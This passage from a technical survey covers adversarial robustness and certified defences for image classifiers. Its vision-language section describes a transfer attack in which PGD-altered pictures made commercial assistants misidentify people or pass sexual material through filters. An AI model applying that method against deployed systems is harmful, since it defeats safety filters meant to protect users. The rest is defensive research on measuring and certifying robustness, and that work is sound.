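2. Compute the loss on the attacked batch, using the true labels.
3. Compute how that loss changes with each weight, and update the weights to lower it.

Training then runs a new attack on the next batch, using the updated weights. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten PGD steps of 2/255. Together they can move a pixel value by 20/255, enough to cross the whole permitted range of 16/255. The network learns to resist only what this inner attack finds, so components that weaken PGD, such as k-WTA, spoil the training too.

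Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation per iteration as ordinary training, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. The finished model is an ordinary network that classifies an image in one forward pass, at the normal speed for its size. The most robust networks are large, though. WideResNet-70-16, a convolutional network that long led the field, needs about 39 billion arithmetic operations to classify one 32 × 32 picture.

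### What TRADES trades

Training only on attacked images lowers accuracy on clean ones. TRADES, a loss that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives the two aims separate terms:

CE(f(x), y) + β · max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

The cross-entropy term CE measures the error on the clean image. The KL divergence measures how far the attack moves the network's probabilities from those for the clean image. It penalises any change of answer, whether or not the original answer was correct, because it doesn't use the label. The weight β sets how much stability under attack counts relative to accuracy on clean images.

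For example, two networks might classify a picture of a cat as either "cat" or "dog". Network A gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the clean picture and 0.5 under attack. Network B gives 0.7 and 0.6. The cross-entropy is 0.105 for A and 0.357 for B, while the divergence is 0.368 for A and 0.022 for B. With β = 0.5, A has the lower total, 0.29 against 0.37. With β = 5, B has the lower total, 0.47 against 1.95. A large β therefore favours a network whose predictions are less confident but change less under attack.

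Increasing the weight β does not always make a network more robust. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with five values of β. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and then fell to 70.69%, so values above 3 reduced clean accuracy without improving robustness. Earlier work on WideResNets had found 5 to be the best value, so the weight has to be tuned again for each architecture.

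### From 47% to 75%

The table gives robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after the 2018 re-evaluation, all measured with AutoAttack. The 47% reported in 2018 was measured with PGD, which tends to give accuracies about a point higher than AutoAttack does on networks like these, so the true starting point was probably a little lower.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
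|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | synthetic | 93.26% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2 (vision transformer) | synthetic | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The 2019 row is a model by Carmon and colleagues that *Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) used as a baseline. The 2020 and 2021 rows are leaderboard entries by Gowal and colleagues, listed in *Auto-ART* (2026). Zekai Wang and colleagues trained the 2023 network, and Bartoldson and colleagues trained the 2024 one. The 2025 network is from Wu and colleagues.

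RobustBench still ranks the 2024 network first because the leaderboard has no entries newer than that year. The vision transformer's 74.97% is 1.26 points higher and is the best figure here for an ordinary network with adversarial training alone. Nothing about a plain transformer suggests gradient masking.

Most of the improvement needs resources that small projects lack. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares training methods on PreActResNet-18, a small network, and the established methods still reach only about 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. One of them, AWP, a 2020 method, gives 81.11% clean and 50.09% robust accuracy. Eight years of better training methods have improved robustness rather little for a small network trained on the original 50,000 photographs.

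Training data makes the clearest difference. Wu and colleagues trained a mid-sized vision transformer, ViT-B/2, for the same number of epochs on different mixtures of real and generated images. With only real images, it reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% under a 40-step PGD attack. With 90% generated images, those figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. The diffusion model that generated the images had learned from CIFAR-10's own training photographs, so the gain did not come from new photographs. The generated images added variety, which stopped the network from memorising its training set.

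Increasing network size or training time adds less, at least at this level. Moving from ViT-B/2 to the larger ViT-L/2 raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.17%, while training ViT-B/2 for three times as long raised it to 72.52%. Reaching the record took both the larger network and five times the training. Architecture also has a small effect. With the same number of training epochs, ViT-B/2 beat WideResNet-70-16 by 0.6 points with a third of the parameters.

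These ingredients interact, and Bartoldson and colleagues tried to work out how. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, and they varied the quality of the images as well. They then fitted the loss after training with a formula borrowed from research on language models:

loss = A/N^p + B/D^q + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. Poorer images raise both B and E. With good images, extra computing power is best used to increase N and D at about the same rate. With poor images, it is better to use more of it to increase N, because additional poor images help less.

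By this measure, the record network of 2023 was too big and had been trained on too little data. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues got 71.59% from a network with 79 million parameters, compared with 70.69% for the record network, which had 267 million. The smaller network also takes less than a third of the compute to run. They reached their 73.71% by using more training compute, over 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

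Adversarial training now also works on full-sized photographs, which Athalye and colleagues still listed as a difficulty in 2018. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the usual budget is half as large, at 4/255, and a transformer called Swin-L has 78.92% clean and 59.56% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in a hundred classes, Wu and colleagues reached 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy.

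### The ceiling near 90%

The fitted loss curve flattens towards a floor, E, which is 0.56 with images from PFGM++, one of the better generators that Bartoldson and colleagues used. The predicted loss at 10²⁵ operations, ten thousand times the scale of their record run, is 0.61. They estimate that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

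The extrapolation is open to doubt because it spans nine orders of magnitude and rests on WideResNets alone. But Bartoldson and colleagues found a reason to expect some ceiling on robustness. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 each classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best network got wrong. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest no longer showed anything clear.

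If people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The agreement is partly luck, because the attack targeted the network rather than people. An attacker who could optimise against human vision would surely find more images that fool people, so the 727 images are better read as a minimum. For at least about 7% of the test set, a change of 8/255 can make the picture stop looking like its label, and a classifier that sees as people do would then give an answer that the benchmark counts as wrong.

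Invalid images explain only part of the present gap. Excluding them raises the 2024 network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human score from 90.46% to 96.46%. Nearly three quarters of the network's failures are on images that people can still recognise.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust training usually compare a network's clean accuracy with that of other robust networks, which hides how much accuracy is lost relative to an ordinary network. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 models on four RobustBench leaderboards with ordinary networks. The gaps below are averages in percentage points.

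| Benchmark | Models | Clean accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary network | Gap to the same or a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

The last column better estimates the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, because the best ordinary networks use different designs and often far more data. The estimate is still rough. For about half the models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used a related one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap falls from 17.47 points to 13.96. Differences in training data, however, make the gap look smaller, since many of the robust networks trained on millions of generated images and their ordinary counterparts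 mostly did not.

The most robust networks lose less clean accuracy than the average robust network. The ten most robust on CIFAR-10 have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, which is 5.85 points below the best ordinary network's 99.50%. They therefore misclassify 6.35% of unattacked images, nearly thirteen times the ordinary network's 0.5%. On ImageNet, the ten most robust trail the best ordinary network by 13.06 points.

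It is hard to say how much of this loss in clean accuracy is unavoidable. In the mixing experiment by Wu and colleagues, generated images raised clean accuracy by 17 points and robust accuracy by about as much, so much of the earlier loss on CIFAR-10 came from a shortage of data rather than a true trade-off. Their largest network reaches 95.76% clean accuracy, which matches an ordinary WideResNet but is still well below the best ordinary networks. The gap has closed much less on the harder datasets.

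### Editing a network after training

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so a way to improve an adversarially trained network with little further computation would be useful. Some researchers make a fixed edit to the network after training, which adds almost nothing to its running time. The edited network is still a static defence, and researchers can test it with the usual attacks.

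Robust Feature Inference edits only the last layer. Everything before that layer turns an image x into a list of features φ(x), and the last layer multiplies the features by a weight vector β_c to get the score for each class c. Singh and colleagues run the training images through the network and find the principal directions in which the features vary. For direction u with variance λ, they compute

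s_c(u) = λ · (β_c · u)²

A direction scores highly if the features vary a lot along it and class c depends heavily on it. For a simplified model of the network, Singh and colleagues proved a lower bound on robustness that is higher when the network relies on such directions. An attacker can shift the features only a limited distance, and a shift matters less where they naturally vary a lot. The method keeps the K best directions for each class and removes the rest from the last layer's weights. The new weights replace the old ones, so the network's parameter count and speed stay the same.

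On Carmon and colleagues' 2019 network, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.53% to 60.72% with K = 10, and to 61.02% with the best K tested. Clean accuracy fell by 0.09 points. The edit introduces no jumps or flat regions, so ordinary gradients still work and AutoAttack is a fair test. The gain looks real but is small, at most about 150 images in 10,000. On a network without adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 1.02% to 4.35%, which is still almost no protection.

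Singh and colleagues also tested the original networks on adversarial examples made against the edited ones. These examples reduced the accuracy of a network trained with PGD to 34.80%, while a direct attack had reduced it only to 42.20%. For a network trained with a loss taken from an attack by Carlini and Wagner, the figures were 3.92% and 40.01%. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that the edited network is stronger. But an attack with full access to a network should not do worse than one made against a nearly identical network. The direct attack, 40 steps of PGD, must have missed many adversarial examples on the originals, so the gains of about two points measured with it are not reliable in either direction, and the AutoAttack figures should be used instead.

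MeanSparse looked like a bigger step. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, insert a small operator before every activation function of an adversarially trained network. For each channel, meaning one type of feature that a layer computes across the whole picture, they record the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training set. The operator then flattens small variations around the mean:

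output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a otherwise

With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, any value from 0.9 to 1.1 becomes 1, and a value of 1.12 passes unchanged. The reasoning is that values near the mean are common and carry little information about the class, yet an attacker can exploit them. Collecting the statistics for a CIFAR-10 network takes under two minutes. On the 2024 record network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, and clean accuracy dropped by 0.05 points.

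The flat band causes the trouble because the derivative is zero inside it and the output jumps at its edges, as it does on a larger scale in k-WTA. If a channel's values follow a bell curve, about 16% of them lie in the band at α = 0.2. A gradient-based attack gets no signal from those values in any layer.

Amini and colleagues acknowledged that their operator masks gradients, and they ran two checks on a ResNet-18. Under the gradient-free Square Attack, the operator at α = 0.2 raised accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30%. However, Square Attack was weak here, since Auto-PGD reduced the unedited network's accuracy to 49.12%. An attack that misses that many adversarial examples can't settle a difference of three points. Their second check was an adaptive attack with a penalty for disturbing any feature inside a flat band, so that it would use its perturbation budget on features that pass through.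 It lowered accuracy from 53.89% to 53.56%, still above the unedited network's 51.56%. But this attack avoids the masked features instead of pushing them out of the band, so it doesn't test for the adversarial examples that a missing gradient could hide.

With BPDA, the attacker does try, because it has a usable derivative inside the band. The results on RobustBench show that the whole improvement from MeanSparse was gradient masking. Under Auto-PGD with BPDA, the edited record network scores 73.10%, which is 0.61 points below the unedited network. On CIFAR-100, MeanSparse had raised a network from 42.67% to 44.78% under AutoAttack, but RobustBench now gives 42.25% as the best known figure, against 42.66% for the unedited version.

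The ImageNet record should be treated with the same caution. MeanSparse raised Swin-L's robust accuracy from 59.56% to 62.12%, and Bunzel lists the edited version as the most robust ImageNet model, but the higher figure comes from AutoAttack alone. Until someone repeats the test with BPDA, 59.56% is the safer number. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a newer add-on gained 4.99 points for a ResNet-18 on a combined set of attacks, several times the gain from Robust Feature Inference. Given the doubts about MeanSparse, a gain that large from changing activations should be tested with an attack built around the new module.

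### Outside the training budget

An adversarially trained network is much less robust to other attacks than to the one used in training. Its accuracy also falls steadily as the perturbation budget grows. The ResNet-18 that Amini and colleagues used for their checks was trained at 8/255. With the edit removed, its accuracy is 68.88% at 4/255, 49.12% at 8/255, 28.12% at 12/255 and 11.97% at 16/255. This smooth decline is expected if the gradients are sound, but it also means that an attacker can lower accuracy further by making the changes slightly more visible.

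Changing the norm that limits an attack can lower a network's accuracy even when the picture looks no worse. *Auto-ART* reports an average gap of 23.5 points across ten RobustBench models between their usual robust accuracy and their worst result over several norms. An attacker may also change very few pixels, but by any amount. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) attacks two ImageNet networks trained for robustness, changing at most 50 pixels, about one in a thousand in a standard-size picture. Its best variant leaves them with 7.4% and 7.8% accuracy. The researchers chose that variant using the same 500 images on which they measured accuracy, so the figures may be slightly too low, but an ℓ∞ defence clearly offers little protection against this kind of attack.

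Training against attacks without a norm limit gives similarly narrow robustness. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over photographs, which people could still classify with over 93% accuracy. ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned on such images learned to cope with patterns of a new shape, but not with patterns in new colours.

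One could train against every kind of attack at once, but adversarial training already takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues trained their best network for 10,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, a dataset of thumbnail images in ten classes. At the speed they report, with 50,000 images per epoch, that takes about 43 hours on a large block of Google's TPU chips.

### Vision-language models

That drawback is one reason why the most widely used systems have gained little from this research. A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. One network, the image encoder, turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model takes that list as input. Many open systems use the encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with their captions.

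Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tested how well the leading commercial systems of spring 2026 resist old attacks. Since they had no access to the systems' weights, they ran plain PGD against several public CLIP models together, altering a picture so that the models would encode it like a different one. They then submitted the altered picture to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 and others. They made hundreds of attempts to get six models to misidentify a person or let sexual or similar material past a filter. Between 22% and 100% of these attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the task.

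Transfer attacks are usually weak, so success rates like these suggest very little robustness. The rates are also lower bounds, since a real attacker could try several altered pictures and keep the one that works. Zhang and colleagues point out that training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because the model answers honestly about a picture it has misread.

Adversarial training can be applied to the encoder alone, which avoids retraining the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues did this in *Robust CLIP* (2024). They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder so that its output for an attacked picture stays close to the original encoder's output for the clean one:

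min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} ‖φ_θ(x + δ) − φ_original(x)‖² ]

The objective needs no labels. Because clean pictures keep roughly their old encodings, the new encoder can replace the old one in a finished vision-language model. The new encoder still has the limits of adversarial training. Schlarmann and colleagues trained at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, smaller than the standard budget for CIFAR-10, and the robust encoder does somewhat worse on clean pictures. It also protects only against changes that resemble those it trained on, whereas someone attacking a public chatbot can make any change that a human viewer will overlook.

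## Which defences come with a proof, and do the proofs need randomness?

When an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They ran 200 steps of PGD with ten random restarts on a picture of an eight, and the network still classified the worst image they found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same budget of 0.1 that changed the answer to "two".

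A certificate rules out any successful attack within the budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, so an adaptive attacker gains nothing from knowing the defence. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and that have a certificate.

A certificate gives no guarantee against adaptive attacks outside its budget. If it covers changes of up to 2/255, it does not cover a change of 3/255 or a sticker on the object. It also proves only that the answer is stable. A model that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the certified region, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

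Programs called complete verifiers can in principle certify any ordinary network by exact search, but the time they need can grow exponentially with the size of the network. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained a seven-layer network that kept 41.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Their verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within its 1,000-second limit. Practical certificates therefore come from classifiers designed to make the proof easy.

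### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel value with the range of values an attacker could give it, then works out a range for each value the network computes from those pixels. For example, a neuron might compute y = x₁ − 2x₂, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest y combines the smallest x₁ with the largest x₂, which gives 0.4 − 2(0.3) = −0.2. The largest y is 0.6 − 2(0.1) = 0.4. So y lies in [−0.2, 0.4], and after a ReLU it lies in [0, 0.4].

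For a whole layer with weights W and biases b, it is quicker to track the centre μ and half-width r of each range:

μ_new = Wμ + b,  r_new = |W|·r

Here |W| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. In the example, the centre is 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the half-width is 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3, which gives the same range. The defender has a certificate if, at the last layer, the lowest possible score of the true class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. The calculation is deterministic and takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

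The ranges always contain every possible value, but they are usually wider than necessary. Ignoring the activation function, suppose a second neuron computes v = x₁ + x₂, which lies in [0.5, 0.9], and the next layer computes v − y. Since v − y = 3x₂, its true range is [0.3, 0.9]. Interval arithmetic gives [0.1, 1.1] because it treats v and y as independent. Reaching 1.1 would require x₁ to be 0.6 in v and 0.4 in y at the same time.

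Each later layer starts with ranges that are already too wide and widens them further, and the excess cannot cancel because |W| has no negative entries. In a deep network with ordinary training, the ranges of the final scores overlap so much that the method cannot prove robustness for any image, even those on which the network is robust.

### Certified training

The remedy is to train the network so that its own interval bounds are tight. Gowal and colleagues collect the worst-case scores ẑ, with the true class at its lowest possible value and every other class at its highest, and train on

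κ · CE(z, y) + (1 − κ) · CE(ẑ, y)

where z is the list of scores for the clean image. Training is unstable if the second term counts fully from the start. They therefore begin with κ = 1 and a budget of zero, then slowly lower κ to 1/2 and raise the budget to its full size. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised certified accuracy from the previous best of 21.78% to 32.04%. An exact solver did the final check, and any image that it could not settle in time counted as a failure.

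In practice, the loosest bounds train the best networks, although more precise bounds exist that track how neurons depend on one another. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to the loose bounds' relative smoothness and continuity, which make the loss easier to minimise. But training on interval bounds alone constrains the network heavily, and a well-tuned version has only 48.51% clean accuracy at this budget.

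Recent methods therefore mix two estimates of the worst-case loss. PGD gives an estimate that is too low, because it may miss the worst perturbation, and interval bounds give one that is too high. A simple mixture is (1 − α)·L_PGD + α·L_IBP. This is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, but it doesn't need to be, because a verifier provides the proof after training. Melis and colleagues replaced the PGD term with one that trains the network's outputs on attacked images to match an adversarially trained teacher's outputs on clean images. They reached 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255. The certified accuracy of ReLU networks at 8/255 has therefore risen by less than four points since 2018.

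Very little of the remaining shortfall comes from weak proofs. The 8/255 network has a proven robust accuracy of 35.84%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 36.69%, so the true figure lies between the two. Most of the shortfall comes from the network itself. Its clean accuracy is 53.69%, while its teacher, which has the same architecture, reaches 73.55% and is also five points more accurate under attack. The strongest adversarially trained networks keep about 75% accuracy under attack at this budget, but they have no proof of robustness.

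### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Another deterministic approach limits how fast the scores can change. A network F has Lipschitz constant L if, for all images x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂

Let the margin be the gap between the highest score and the next highest. Suppose the attacker adds δ, which changes the list of scores by Δ. The lead over a rival class j changes by Δ_y − Δ_j. This is the dot product of Δ with a vector that has 1 in one place, −1 in another and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the lead can shrink by at most √2·‖Δ‖₂, which is at most √2·L·‖δ‖₂. The answer therefore cannot change within the radius

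R = margin / (√2 · L)

With a margin of 1.2 and L = 1, the radius is 1.2/1.414, or about 0.85. A single forward pass gives the margin and therefore the certificate.

The defender needs a value for L, and the product of the layers' constants gives an upper bound on it. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector, and ReLU's constant is 1. For most ordinary networks, this bound is too large to be useful. If each of ten layers can stretch a vector threefold, the bound is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and a margin of 1.2 certifies a radius of only 0.000014. A k-WTA network has no finite constant, because its outputs jump.

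Designers therefore build every layer with a constant of 1, usually from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. An ordinary training step would make the matrices non-orthogonal, and Brau and colleagues describe several ways to deal with this. A penalty in the loss can keep the weights approximately orthogonal. The designer can instead compute the weights from free parameters θ with a formula such as exp(θ − θᵀ), which always gives an orthogonal matrix. The optimiser can also move only along the curved set of orthogonal matrices.

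In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) moved along the set, which let them train networks with up to two billion parameters. They also proved that if a convolution filters each channel separately, wraps around at the picture's edges and preserves all distances, its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the picture and perhaps flip its sign. Their network therefore uses no convolutions and mixes information between neighbouring places by shifting some channels.

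A small Lipschitz constant L doesn't help if the margin is also small, so the training loss has to reward large margins. A common choice is max(0, √2·L·ε − margin), with the margin measured from the true class's score. This loss stops penalising an image once the certificate covers the budget ε. Transformers are also hard to certify because attention multiplies the input by itself, so its output can change arbitrarily fast. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks, although a vision transformer holds the record for adversarial training.

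The same idea works for ℓ∞ changes with a different kind of neuron, which outputs the largest difference between its inputs and a stored list of values, max |zᵢ − wᵢ|, plus a bias. If no input moves by more than ε, neither does the output. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) describes this neuron and generalises it in a network called SortNet, which sorts the differences and can give weight to all of them. Each score can then move by at most ε, so a certificate needs a margin of more than 2ε. SortNet has 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the highest figure that Melis and colleagues list.

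All of these proofs assume exact arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives counterexamples in which rounding makes a certificate false. A careful implementation has to allow for rounding error.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. Given an image, g returns the class that f most often assigns to copies of the image with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each pixel value.

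*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how large a region this protects. Suppose f answers "cat" on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. An attacker who shifts the image by δ also shifts the distribution of noisy copies by δ. The defender knows nothing else about f, so the proof has to cover the worst case, in which f loses as many "cat" answers as possible after the shift.

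That worst f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with all the non-cat answers on the side towards which the attacker is moving. Along that direction, the noise is a one-dimensional bell curve. For a share p of the copies to fall on the cat side, the boundary must be at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. After the move, the share of "cat" answers is

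Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius R is about 0.58. This radius is tight, because for any perturbation longer than R, some classifier f has the same share p but gives a g that changes its answer.

The noise in this example is much larger than the perturbation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the typical length of the noise is 0.25 × √3072, or about 14, which is roughly 24 times the certified radius. The classifier f must therefore be accurate on very noisy images, which is why Cohen and colleagues trained it on them.

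### What is random about smoothing

The ideal smoothed classifier g is a deterministic function, because the probability that f labels a noisy copy of an image "cat" is fixed for each image. Cohen and colleagues note that Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, so the certificate is a form of Lipschitz bound.

But nobody can compute those shares exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates them by sampling. Cohen and colleagues ran f on 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then on 100,000 new ones to find a lower bound on p. For each image, the method has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius within which g isn't robust. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius at σ = 0.25 is about 0.57, close to the 0.58 that an exact share of 99% would give. If 99 of only 100 copies agree, it is about 0.34.

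The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the defender can conclude only that p is at least α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error. At α = 0.001, the largest possible radius is 1.5σ with 100 samples, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000.

Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Answering without a certificate took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 samples, but the method then declined to answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation slightly shorter than R, which may bring the vote close to a tie and make the system abstain, even though the ideal g would not change its answer.

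Hu and colleagues argue that the chance of error makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing it requires significantly more samples. The formula above suggests that, even without more samples, the effect on the radius is modest. With 100,000 samples, lowering the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.8σ to 3.5σ. They also object that smoothing needs thousands of forward passes for each image, which is harder to answer. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification enough to test it on a Raspberry Pi, but its figures depend on a linearised model of the network. Reusing the same noise for every query would not help either, because the resulting deterministic classifier loses the certificate.

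### Smoothing without sampling

For some threats, the defender can run every case instead of sampling. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi did this first for patch attacks, in which the attacker may change one small area of the picture in any way. If a picture is 32 columns wide, the defender classifies it 32 times, each time blanking out all but a band of four neighbouring columns (wrapping around at the edge), and then takes a vote.

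A patch five columns wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the bands. At worst, all eight votes move from the leading class to its rival, which reduces the lead by 16. If the leader has 25 votes and the rival 7, the lead is 18, and no such patch can change the result. The certificate involves no chance because the defender counts all 32 votes.

*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) extends the idea to attacks with an ℓ1 limit, which caps the sum of the sizes of all changes to pixel values. Its method replaces noise with random thresholds. Each threshold splits the range of possible pixel values in two, and the network receives only the midpoint of the part in which the value falls. If the attacker changes a value by three of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, the network's input changes only when the threshold lies within those three steps.

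Gaussian smoothing needs independent noise for every value, which creates too many combinations to run. The threshold argument only adds up each value's chance of crossing its threshold, so the thresholds don't need to be independent. They can all move together, each with its own fixed offset. In the simplest version, this leaves only 255 distinct cases, and the defender runs them all.

If the attacker's changes add up to k steps, at most k of the 255 runs can differ, and each can reduce the lead by two votes. A vote of 200 to 30 is therefore safe against any changes that add up to 84 steps. Spreading the thresholds over a wider range protects against larger changes, but it takes more runs and hides more of the picture in each run.

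### Why Gaussian smoothing suits ℓ2 and not ℓ∞

The radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p) doesn't depend on the number of pixels. Larger pictures help, because a shape that covers more pixels stays recognisable under stronger noise, so the defender can use a larger σ. Smoothing also treats the network as a black box, so it benefits from improvements in ordinary classifiers. These advantages made smoothing the first certified defence to work on full-sized ImageNet photographs, where Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0. Within that radius, an attacker could change a thousand pixel values by 8 steps each on the 0–255 scale.

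An ℓ∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to ε. For an image with d values, the allowed region is a cube whose corners are at an ℓ2 distance of ε·√d from the original. To certify the whole cube, smoothing needs an ℓ2 radius at least that large. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 2/255 requires a radius of 0.43, and 8/255 requires 1.74. On a standard ImageNet image, which has 150,528 values, 4/255 requires about 6.1.

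A better analysis of Gaussian noise can't avoid this conversion, because Cohen and colleagues proved that the share p alone can certify a ball and nothing beyond it. Other researchers have used differently shaped noise to certify other regions, but *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) also notes a line of negative results for smoothing. Interval bounds, by contrast, start from a separate range for each pixel value, which is exactly the ℓ∞ budget.

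### The strongest certificates of 2025 and 2026

The best smoothing results now use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. It cleans each noisy copy in one step before an ordinary classifier labels it. The proof still holds because the cleaner and the classifier together are another f. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, noticed that the cleaned copies differ from real photographs when the model misestimates the noise. They trained the classifier on the noise that caused the most error, which raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.0 from 59% to 64%.

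The table compares certified accuracies at the same norm and budget. Where a paper reports only a slightly larger radius, its figure is a lower bound on the accuracy at the table's budget. The last column gives the number of network runs needed to certify one image.

| Dataset and budget | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.25 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | at least 68.6% | 1 |
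| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.25 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 75.2% | 69.6% | 10,100 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.42 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.42 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 75.2% | at least 62.8% | 10,100 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | 64% | 10,100 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Certified training, Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% | 1, plus a verifier |
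| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Smoothing, converted from ℓ2 | 75.2% | at least 62.8% | 10,100 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | 1 |

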